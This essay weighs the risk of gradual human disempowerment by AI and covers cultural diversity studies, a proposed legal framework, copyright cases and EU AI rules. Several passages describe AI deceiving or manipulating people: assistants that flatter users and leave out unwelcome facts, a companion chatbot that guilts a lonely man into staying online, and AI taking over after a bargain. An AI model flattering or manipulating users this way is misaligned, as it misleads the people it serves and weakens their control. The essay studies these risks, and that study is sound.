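Another commenter offered a better defence of demand. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because no equally witty writer flattered it. AI would end that scarcity. If groups in favour of human control paid for 1% of AI-made content and their opponents paid for 99%, both might still produce work about as engaging as people can absorb, and readers would choose the view they found more appealing. This is a good answer to the fear that the biggest spender will drown out everyone else, but it only partly answers Kulveit, because what readers find appealing depends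 on what they have already read.

Demand also reflects how much people can spend rather than how many people want something, and Davidson expects money to be very unevenly spread. For example, whether anyone makes films in a language with 50,000 speakers depends on what those speakers can pay between them. AI would help by making a film cheap enough for a small audience to fund, but a family that owns nothing would still need an income. Davidson suggests the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

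The family would then own a little capital, which is better than depending on a new payment every year. It would still need the state to enforce its property rights, and if it lost its fund and couldn't earn wages, it would have nothing to fall back on. It might also be barred from the best investments. One reply noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson agreed that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. His argument gives good reason to expect that some people will still influence culture, but much less reason to expect that most will.

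### How quickly people can learn from each other

Copying people who flourish works only if others can see the harm and trace it to its cause before the culture changes. Smoking took decades to show its effects, but cigarettes stayed much the same while doctors studied them. An AI system could rewrite a feed every week. By the time one group of teenagers was visibly harmed by a certain kind of story or companion, their younger siblings might be using something different. Neither Davidson nor Kulveit estimates how fast the harm would appear or how fast people would learn, so it is hard to say who is right in general.

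This correction is also in tension with Davidson's economics. Today a man who watches videos all day does badly partly because he isn't working. If he lived on capital that an AI system managed for him, he could watch all day and grow richer. His friends might think less of him, but he would keep his spending power and with it his influence over what gets made. The correction would have to work through health, happiness and reputation, which strangers can't observe as easily as a lost job.

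### Waiting, and handing over decisions

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would be easier to deal with later, because it would happen slowly and visibly, and by then people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He would work now on hostile AI and AI-enabled coups, since it may be too late to resist either once it becomes apparent. He also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Millions of systems could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, and if they were aligned enough to try, each generation would probably make the next better aligned.

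Duvenaud concedes some of this. He describes gradual disempowerment as much less ready for practical work than the risk of AI turning on its developers, and he expects that AI systems aligned to particular people will eventually start working on the problem for them. Waiting for that help is reasonable where people can undo the damage, but it is a poor plan for a language whose last fluent speakers are in their eighties, or for a craft that passes from master to apprentice, because the people who know them may die before better AI arrives in ten years.

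Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI is aligned and more capable, he thinks refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake. This seems right for running a power grid but is less convincing for culture, partly because adults decide for a child expecting that the child will later decide for himself. An AI system might choose better friends for a woman than she could, but she would have less practice in working out what she wants from them.

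### Whether advisers would warn people in time

Much of the case for alignment depends on people getting good advice and using it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this point in an early comment on the paper's announcement. If AI systems reliably do what their users intend, people can ask where a policy will lead, and choose another if told they will lose control.

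Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, turns this into a proposal. Each person would have a competitive, aligned AI representative that invested their money as skilfully as other people's representatives invested theirs. It would warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy, and would point out choices they might regret on reflection. They could also tell it not to give such advice. To make this more likely, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms customise their models, so that those firms could compete to align the models with users.

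Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, found that he could argue either side. His pessimistic argument, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", is that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't give them the wisdom they lack. Religious fundamentalists, for example, would avoid an assistant known to weaken people's faith. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen.

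Byrnes's best example is the American officials who blocked COVID testing early in the pandemic. He doubts that any of them would have asked an AI whether to block it. A junior official would have asked what the standard procedure was, and a senior one would have asked how to avoid embarrassment. A truthful assistant could have answered both questions correctly without leading to any more testing.

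Developers could instead build assistants that favour the preferences a user would endorse on reflection. But then, as Byrnes says, the wisdom comes from the developers, and the assistant is steering its user. Greenblatt's version leaves the user in control but lets her switch off the warnings she most needs. I don't think any design avoids this trade-off entirely, though an assistant that gave one unwelcome warning and then dropped the subject would be a sensible compromise.

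Even people who listened might be unable to act. Duvenaud called Greenblatt's objection obvious and said the paper hadn't directly addressed it. He answers, though he isn't certain, that AI representatives won't necessarily solve collective problems. He thinks that depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several local governments in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to end the race. They might also commit in advance to positions that made agreement impossible. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it.

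A participant on the paper's side used a simple model to describe the competitive pressure. Two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge, so it loses. Greenblatt replied that if alignment were solved, this condition would put B at almost no disadvantage. B's AI could seek power as A's does and still let people decide how to use the resources in the end. Keeping people alive would also be cheap, since feeding everyone takes around 1% of world GDP.

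Greenblatt also worked out the cost if alignment was not yet solved. Suppose B's lead is equally likely to be anything from three months behind A to three months ahead, so that B normally wins half the time. If B pauses for a month to work on safety, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work then succeeds half the time, the chance that B wins with its people in control is

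2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Greenblatt treats this as a burden B bears once, after which aligned AI helps to align its successors. His critics expect safety to remain a burden, in which case B would face similar odds repeatedly. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the two sides can agree about competition and still expect very different outcomes.

Kulveit's fuller reply, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025), is that companies and states will have AI systems too, and theirs may be more powerful. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers have human brains like hers. In future her cheap assistant might face a system with vastly more computing power. A company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal assistants would each serve a different client.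 Kulveit still thinks personal assistants would help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

A critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what an AI adviser could do for a menial worker whose job robots could do better. The adviser might see exactly what was going wrong, but the worker would have nothing to bargain with. If he lived in a democracy, he would have a vote, and the adviser could help him use it well. That would be worth a good deal as long as votes still had some influence.

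Good advice might even speed up the loss. Drawing on personal experience, *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* gives about an 80% chance that successful delegation leads to more delegation, with good advice driving the loop. It gives only about a 40% chance that this adds up to meaningful long-term disempowerment rather than ordinary, useful help.

### When people prefer flattery

Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In one version, AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and people adopt ideologies that excuse handing it more and more. He found this coherent but doubted that culture would change so far. Radical change often comes as older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. Someone replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch.

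In the more troubling version, alignment is solved. Developers know how to make AI truthful, but customers prefer assistants that praise them and their political faction. Companies sell what customers like, and truthful models make the companies look bad. Before long they don't want to admit, even internally, that their products flatter people. States likewise choose systems that justify their competitive policies. In the end almost nobody has a truthful AI to consult, and no warning comes. A few people who insisted on the truth might keep their share of the world's wealth, but Davidson imagines that share as less than 1%, and they would be outvoted on how to use the rest.

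For instance, a broadcaster might ask its assistant whether AI-written dramas are harming the country's culture. The assistant replies that audiences have never been happier, which may well be true, but leaves out that hardly any young writers are learning the trade. The broadcaster got the answer it wanted, so intent alignment in Christiano's sense need not have failed.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that the danger was large. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful models, and companies could keep some for internal use. These points are fair for software or accounts, but less reassuring for culture, where people can check very little. A truthful model inside a company also doesn't help the public unless somebody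 there passes on its answers.

### What counts as solved, and whether influence matters

Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that handles conflicts between those wants in ways that aren't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI is aligned in this sense and no small group ends up in control. If "aligned" meant carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, he would agree with Davidson. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also uses solved alignment to mean that AI is aligned to a given user and developer, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

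The definition doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Davidson said that even on Kulveit's modest version he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. A co-author of Kulveit's imagined powerful people accepting a bargain in which they stay rich for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Davidson thought this must involve misalignment, since people with aligned AI could instead hand over to one that represented their interests. The co-author replied that it didn't, because people often give up long-term interests for short-term gains. The two disagree about whether solving alignment includes saving people from their own short-sightedness, and a technical result could hardly settle that.

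The other disagreement is about whether losing influence is bad in itself. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, suggested in a comment to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025 that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. Duvenaud responded to a similar suggestion, that people could come to count AI systems as part of their moral community. He objected that any takeover looks desirable to people who change their values to favour the winner, and asked whether the AI systems would count us as part of their moral community.

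Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, and cares much less about who makes them. Suppose an AI system takes over a town's summer festival and everyone enjoys it more than the one they used to run. On his view, they have probably gained. Kulveit's main worry is that if the festival later got worse, the town would no longer be able to do much about it. Reliable evidence that AI-run institutions stay good without human influence would largely resolve that worry, but not the objection of a resident who liked the old festival because she and her neighbours had made it.

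## The view that law must protect culture and agency

Supporters of legal protection want societies to pass laws while they still control their culture, much as a town that feared losing control of its festival could pass a rule in time to keep it. *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI*, a short appeal from the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, asks what "new norms, legal protections, and fundamental rights" people need. Parts of the Pro-Human AI Declaration would also be hard to enforce without legislation.

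The case for law starts from the idea that variety and a shared social life benefit everybody, so no single user or company has much reason to protect them. A company that limits its AI to protect them may also lose customers to one that doesn't. And if AI changes what people want, they may never object to what they have lost.

### What one person gains and everyone loses

When writers take ideas from an AI system, each may produce better work while readers as a whole get less variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four short metaphors for things like a boring class or a messy room. Some worked alone, some could use metaphors suggested by GPT-4o, and some thought up their own and had AI help only with explaining them.

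Raters who did not know who had used AI then scored the results. Native speakers who received ideas scored about 5 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise than those who worked alone, and about 3 points higher for aptness and explanation. Non-native speakers gained nearly 4 points for aptness and explanation but showed no measurable gain in novelty. The metaphors in both groups became more alike. When AI helped only with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people working alone, but non-native speakers' average ratings no longer clearly improved.

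A writer who wants a high rating therefore has some reason to use the ideas and little reason to care that her metaphor now resembles a stranger's. The gains and the task were both very small, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the incentive than for its strength. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that the loss of variety grows as more people use the same AI agent.

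Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, show how such incentives could leave even AI users worse off. In their mathematical model, people work in pairs and share the value of what they produce. Each person can do the work, hand it to AI or do nothing, and people copy whoever is doing better. Using AI takes less effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train later models on the output of earlier ones. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

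With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, two people who both do the work themselves each get 4.5 in value for 2 in effort, a net gain of 2.5. The first person to switch to AI gets the same value for 1.5 in effort, so he gains 3. Others copy him, and the quality of AI work drops. Adoption levels off when half the population uses AI. At that point, people who do the work themselves get 4.25 in value for 2 in effort, and AI users get 3.75 for 1.5. Both groups gain 2.25, less than the 2.5 everyone gained before AI, and nobody can do better by switching back alone.

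In this model, average welfare is highest when one person in eight uses AI, which is a quarter of the share that individual choice produces. The model therefore supports limiting AI use more than banning it.

All of this depends on AI output getting worse with use, but developers can filter their training data, and language models have kept improving as machine-written text has spread across the web. Collapse is more plausible in fiction and poetry, where there are no answers to check and a stale style could go unnoticed. Baumann and colleagues want developers to detect and label AI-made material before it enters training data. They think this requires policy because it may substantially raise developers' costs.

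A study of parents provides evidence that people feel trapped by each other's choices. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's education, in a set-up that rewarded honest answers. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students with AI access later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. Reading this made them much more pessimistic about AI but hardly changed what they would pay. It did make them more likely to prefer a world where no student could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

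The researchers compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the best choice for herself given what others do, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits only some of the parents, since many did not want a ban. Around a fifth gave fear of their child falling behind as their reason, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a summary from a research centre involved in the study. More information won't help parents who feel trapped much, but a school could set one rule for every pupil, which would be a kind of public rule, though much narrower than a national law.

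Social media is an older example. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found that American college students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 to keep it for four weeks while other people kept theirs. But they would also pay an average of $24 for the whole campus, themselves included, to go without it. A company that looked only at the first figure would miss this and conclude that its users were happy.

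*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again. That fits Davidson's scenario in which companies sell flattery because customers prefer it. A company that wants to flatter less may therefore fear losing customers to a rival. A rule that bound every company would remove that fear, at least within the country that made it.

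However, variety need not collapse without a law. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related model in which AI erodes the knowledge people share, but this knowledge collapses only if people sharply cut their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Curiosity or professional norms may sustain that effort. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) finds that as people keep working with AI, they move away from its first suggestions and recover much, though not all, of the lost variety. The case for law is stronger where people have little reason to make an effort themselves, as with homework they find pointless.

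### Memetic capture

In *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo turns these concerns into a detailed legal design. Memetic capture is a process in which AI agents gradually take over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about their culture. Eventually, culture no longer mainly serves people or responds to what they want, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

Sahoo distinguishes three kinds of displacement, illustrated here with music. Production displacement happens when AI-made songs take listeners and income from human musicians. Selection displacement happens when AI systems determine which songs reach which people, so listeners have little influence over what spreads. This could happen even in a country where all the musicians were human. Participation displacement happens when people talk about songs with AI companions and tutors instead of friends and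 teachers. Sahoo considers this the most profound of the three, because people work out their values largely through each other.

The reflexivity problem is the main reason for acting early. It follows from Kulveit's point that culture forms people's tastes. If AI changes those tastes, the loss may simply feel like wanting something different. Few people boycott a thing they have come to like, and voters rarely punish a government for allowing it. Sahoo therefore wants rules in place before new AI products spread, because complaints may never come.

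This argument is hard to test because people who are content with AI music may be captured or may just like the music. Those who complain about it are at most partly captured.

It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence from parents and students, many of whom knew what they would prefer but couldn't get it alone. Ordinary democratic law can respond if people usually notice a loss, but if they usually don't, it is hard to see who would write the right rules. Sahoo treats social media as the nearest precedent for weak governance of culture, yet the TikTok users were able to wish it didn't exist. The reflexivity problem is more convincing over generations, because people don't miss a kind of song they have never heard.

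### Four tiers of rules

The framework in *Memetic Capture* has four tiers, and the paper works through them for a companion chatbot service that operates in several countries.

First, an index tracks how far people still make, choose and share their own culture, and companies whose AI products reach a large audience must report their effect on it every quarter. For the chatbot service, regulators would look at how much of users' social time it takes up, whether it steers them towards particular life choices, and how many languages and styles of relationship it supports.

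Permanent citizens' assemblies form the second tier. A lottery picks the members, with guaranteed seats for groups such as Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and diaspora communities, and independent experts advise them. The assemblies' decisions bind regulators and take precedence over companies' standards, but courts can review them for compliance with fundamental rights. Assemblies might have different priorities, such as addressing emotional dependence on chatbots or preserving grandparents' role as advisers.

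The guaranteed seats partly reflect a belief that cultural variety makes a society resilient, as biodiversity does for an ecosystem. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) gives this some support from simulations in which a diverse industry that was completely disrupted still did better than a uniform one that wasn't disrupted. But cultures, unlike industries, have no agreed measure of success, so the result may not apply to them.

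Deployment standards turn the assemblies' decisions into enforceable rules. The chatbot service might have to disclose that its companions are artificial, avoid designs that exploit loneliness, and refer users to human help in a crisis or after long dependence. Other standards would let communities refuse the use of their cultural material in AI training, require outside audits of training data, and make AI companies share licensing revenue with human creators. Sahoo intends the revenue rule to keep creative work financially viable, but a songwriter could receive that money even if hardly anyone heard her songs.

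The last tier is coordination between countries. AI-made culture crosses borders easily, and a country with strict rules may put itself at a disadvantage. Sahoo proposes an international body that would give small cultural communities more weight than the size of their economies would give them. It would negotiate mutual recognition of standards, so a company that met one country's rules could sell in others, and it could recommend a joint pause on high-risk products if the index fell sharply worldwide.

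### Working the index

The index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1, and each country's assembly chooses the weights. The table shows a made-up country that weights each score at 0.25.

| Score | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to human-made work | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what to distribute that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | 0.3 | 0.3 |
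| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with each other and not with AI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI output divided by variety of human work, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **0.6** | **0.6** |

At the start, the index is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.6. Production then falls by 0.2 and diversity rises by 0.2, so the index stays at 0.6 even though AI-made work's share of people's attention rises from 40% to 60%.

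The departure of human artists could cause both changes. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly over more categories. If human work lost about 22% of its entropy while AI output stayed the same, the diversity score would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the country had lost variety. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline may shrink and proposes that assemblies then adjust the required minimum for diversity.

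The trigger for a regulatory review avoids the problem with the total because it applies to each score separately. A review begins when any score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If an assembly set the limit at five points, a 20-point fall in the production score within a year would start a review regardless of the diversity score.

A slow decline is harder to catch. If participation fell by 0.04 every year, it would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 in ten years without triggering a review. People would go from spending a fifth of their social time with AI to three fifths. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) warns of this kind of loss, in which each narrowing looks small but the effect accumulates. The example is also a counterexample to a formal result in *Memetic Capture*, that cultural harm cannot spread to politics and the economy undetected for longer than the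 trigger period. The proof relies on the fall being fast enough to trigger a review.

A fixed warning level for participation would detect the decline. Sahoo mentions warning thresholds but says little about how they would work, and requires a minimum only for diversity. A fixed level would also cause false alarms, because the participation score falls even when time with a chatbot doesn't replace time with people. If a man talks to his neighbours for four hours a week and then adds an hour with a chatbot, his score falls from 1 to 0.8.

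### Giving the state power over culture

Kulveit and colleagues share the worry behind such proposals, but they also warn that fixing one system can move the problem to another, which they call a shifted burden. That warning applies to these proposals too. If the state decides which cultural expression is acceptable, citizens depend on it for some of the ideas they would use to criticise it, perhaps just when the state no longer depends on their taxes.

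The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. An official can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is artificial without judging anything else it says. The diversity score requires much more judgement, because somebody has to list aesthetic traditions and "value frameworks" and sort works into them. A government that disliked a protest movement could file the movement's songs under an older folk tradition, and the score might then hardly change if the songs disappeared.

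*Memetic Capture* doesn't address the shifted burden directly, but its design spreads power. Assemblies rather than ministers set the standards, their membership rotates, they publish how they chose the index's weights, and courts can review their decisions. The paper admits that organised interests could still capture an assembly. These safeguards would probably restrain a government that already obeyed its courts. They would do much less to restrain one that chose the judges and the assembly's advisers, and such a government might welcome a legal reason to supervise culture.

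### Assemblies with changed tastes

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that giving citizens more power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. Assembly members would use the same chatbots and hear the same songs as everyone else. If the reflexivity problem is as serious as Sahoo believes, they might see nothing to correct. They would also control the weights and the review trigger, so an assembly that had stopped caring about human company could give participation almost no weight.

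*Memetic Capture* replies that assemblies should rule on new kinds of AI product before anyone's tastes change. That works reasonably well for a product nobody has used, but it helps less with recommendation feeds that people have used for years, or with an assembly in 2040 whose youngest members grew up with AI companions. Guaranteed seats for different communities might help more, because AI is unlikely to have changed all of them in the same way.

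An assembly could also understand the risks and still choose more AI. Sahoo thinks the framework must respect that choice while preserving the means to reverse it, and calls this "a genuine tension without clean resolution". Sahoo concedes that an official statement of a community's values might freeze values its members still argue about. To limit this, Sahoo would have assemblies renew their decisions regularly.

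### Approval before release

Assemblies that work in 18-month cycles can't keep up with AI developers, so Sahoo would make new classes of cultural AI product wait for approval until the company shows that its product is culturally safe. Sahoo proves that a new class does no cultural harm during the review, but only because nobody is allowed to use it, which also means nobody benefits from it. For example, a new kind of storytelling tool for a small language might spend a year or more in review while children got used to reading in a bigger one.

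Requiring approval in advance also restricts speech. Suppose a novelist wants to publish an interactive story in which AI characters argue with the reader about religion. If that counted as a new class of product, she would need permission before publishing it, and "cultural safety" could easily come to mean offending nobody. This is milder than licensing individual books, because she could publish freely with any tool in an approved class. But officials and assembly members would still decide which new forms of expression people could try.

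*Memetic Capture* never discusses free speech. The closest it comes is giving courts the power to review an assembly's decisions for compliance with fundamental rights. That review would happen only after the decision, so the novelist would presumably have to wait for the case to finish. A narrower law could require approval only for products such as companion chatbots for children and let everything else launch subject to later review. That would restrict much less speech, but it would mostly give up Sahoo's protection against changes that adults don't notice.

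## What existing law does for creative work and personal relationships

Existing law contains little like the citizens' assemblies and cultural approvals that Sahoo proposes. The rules that now affect AI in creative work and personal relationships come mostly from copyright, consumer protection and product safety. Lawmakers in those fields usually have in mind a person with a specific complaint, such as a novelist whose book was copied or a parent whose child was harmed. This approach is much better suited to dealing with copying than with a gradual loss of cultural variety.

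### Who counts as an author

American copyright requires a human author. The leading AI case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, recounted in Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture on its own. The US Copyright Office refused to register the copyright, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, points out that the Copyright Act never defines "author", but the court held that an author has to be human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. That leaves the ruling in place, although the justices could still consider human authorship in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider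 Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

Thaler's case was unusually clear because he claimed no creative role for himself, whereas most people who use AI contribute something. In guidance from January 2025, the Copyright Office said that writing prompts is not enough by itself for copyright, because a prompt gives too little control over the result. A person can still hold copyright in the words or images she made herself, and in the creative choices she made when selecting, arranging or changing the AI's output.

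*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for the licensing non-profit Creative Commons, illustrates this case-by-case approach with two pictures. Ankit Sahni gave an AI tool his own photograph and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a style reference, and the Copyright Office refused to register the result. Kent Keirsey's *A Single Piece of American Cheese* became the first AI-assisted image to gain copyright protection in the United States. His registration covers his selection and arrangement of many AI-generated fragments. Other countries may require less human input. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image because the user had chosen the prompts and settings.

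The American rule that copyright requires a human author encourages human authorship only through an incentive. It prohibits nothing and binds only people who want to claim copyright. A film studio that wants to stop others from copying its characters has a reason to keep human artists involved. A streaming service that needs background music for a sleep playlist has much less reason, since it earns money from subscriptions whether or not anyone owns the music. It may even prefer music that nobody owns, because nobody can charge for its use.

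Daren Tang, director general of the World Intellectual Property Organization, wants human creators to remain at the centre of the copyright system (People's Daily Online, *Human creators must remain at center of copyright system*, 2026). The human authorship rule could keep them there even if copyright covered a shrinking share of what people read and hear.

### Training on human work

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, songs and pictures to train AI models, and courts disagree about when this requires permission. In the United States, the question is usually whether the copying is fair use, which depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

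In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the piracy claims. Under the judge's reasoning, a company can still buy one copy of each book, scan it and train on it without asking the author.

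Hollich also lists a ruling that reached the opposite result, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research service, which is much closer to ordinary copying by a competitor than training a chatbot on novels is.

Two European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its model and by reproducing them in answers. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store the pictures it learned from. Getty had dropped its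 claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain.

The two courts applied different laws to different systems, so both rulings could be right. Their disagreement still matters, because if a model contains copies, a copyright owner can object wherever a company distributes it. If it doesn't, a company may be able to train the model in a permissive country and sell it everywhere else.

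*Like Company v. Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot retrieved its articles and used them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026. He regards the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. He adds that EU law generally permits training anyway, under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights in machine-readable form. Research bodies have a separate exception without an opt-out, and Hollich cites a German case that allows non-profit ones to collect works for training datasets.

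Szpunar is stricter about the chatbot's answers. Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his test, which depends partly on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, and partly on how much of the article's wording the answer reuses. A chatbot is free to tell a reader that the mayor has resigned, because nobody owns a fact. But it may infringe the publisher's rights if it follows the article's wording so closely that she no longer needs to open the article. The company running the chatbot is responsible if such copying is part of its business model or if it fails to take credible measures against the copying. This advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

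Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The objection matters because the right to refuse is worth little to someone who would lose too much by using it. A local newspaper that gets most of its readers through Google might well accept a poor deal or none.

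All these rulings bind AI companies and benefit copyright owners. They support human authorship when the money reaches writers and composers, but a publisher could license its archive and use the fee to replace its reporters. Szpunar (2026) remarks in the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law can address "only a small fraction" of AI's implications.

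### Voices and faces

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. A singer whose voice is imitated has to rely on other laws, which vary from place to place. In 2024, Tennessee extended its protection of name and likeness to voices, including simulated ones. California courts have let singers sue over imitations in advertisements since 1988, when Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford.

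The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a national right to authorise or forbid highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. It would apply to those who make or publish unauthorised replicas, and online platforms would have to remove them after a complaint. A living adult could license a replica for no more than ten years at a time, so a young singer could not sign away her voice for life in her first contract.

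Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright act in 2025 to create a broader right. Everyone, famous or not, could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice that others share without consent. Performing artists would also have a right to object to imitations of their performances. Both rights would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

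These rules mostly serve individual choice, because they let a person decide what others do with her identity. They also help human authorship when a producer would otherwise copy a singer instead of hiring her. They do little for variety, because a synthetic narrator with a Jutland accent can take work from every narrator in Jutland without infringing anyone's likeness, as long as it resembles nobody in particular.

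### Europe's planned strategy for culture

Cultural variety gets more attention in the debate over the European Commission's AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors, which is expected in 2027, according to Open Future's *A different kind of AI, not just more of it* (2026). Such a strategy sets priorities and can direct funding, but it doesn't bind companies as a statute does.

The centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament wants Europe to use AI while protecting creators, safeguarding cultural diversity and making sure artists can still earn a living (*Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions*, 2026). CCIA Europe, whose parent association represents communications and technology firms, answered the Commission's call for evidence in September 2026.

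About 80 organisations, including national libraries, archives and museums, have asked the Commission to support "Public AI". Open Future, a non-profit that helped draft the policy paper behind the request, describes this as AI that is accountable to the public and runs on infrastructure under public control. The organisations also want developers who receive EU support and use public collections to contribute something in return. Open Future criticises the Commission's existing approach for treating every sector as a market for AI and measuring progress by adoption.

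If the Commission agreed, a library with a large collection in Latvian could help decide how a Latvian model works, not just supply its data. That would serve variety between cultures much more directly than a copyright claim. It would do less for human authorship, because a good Latvian model could also write novels in Latvian.

### Manipulation and human oversight in the EU

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, combines a few bans with duties that depend on a system's risk. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed some of these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a list of the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the Act "was delayed", because the existing bans and labelling duties continued and the EU added two new bans. The table uses the dates in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026).

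| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Companies that supply AI systems and those that use them professionally | 2 February 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made content so that machines can detect it | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
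| Visibly label deep fakes and some texts on public matters | Professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep high-risk systems under human oversight | Companies that supply them and professional users | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The ban on manipulation is the rule that most directly protects people's capacity to form their own aims. It covers techniques that work below a person's awareness or are deliberately manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the technique also seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

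Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will be heartbroken if he logs off, and he stays up until three every night. A regulator might have a case if he lost his job or his health. The case would be much weaker if the only effect was that he saw less of his friends. The hypothetical writing assistant described at the start clearly wouldn't break the ban, because it deceives nobody and no single suggestion does much harm.

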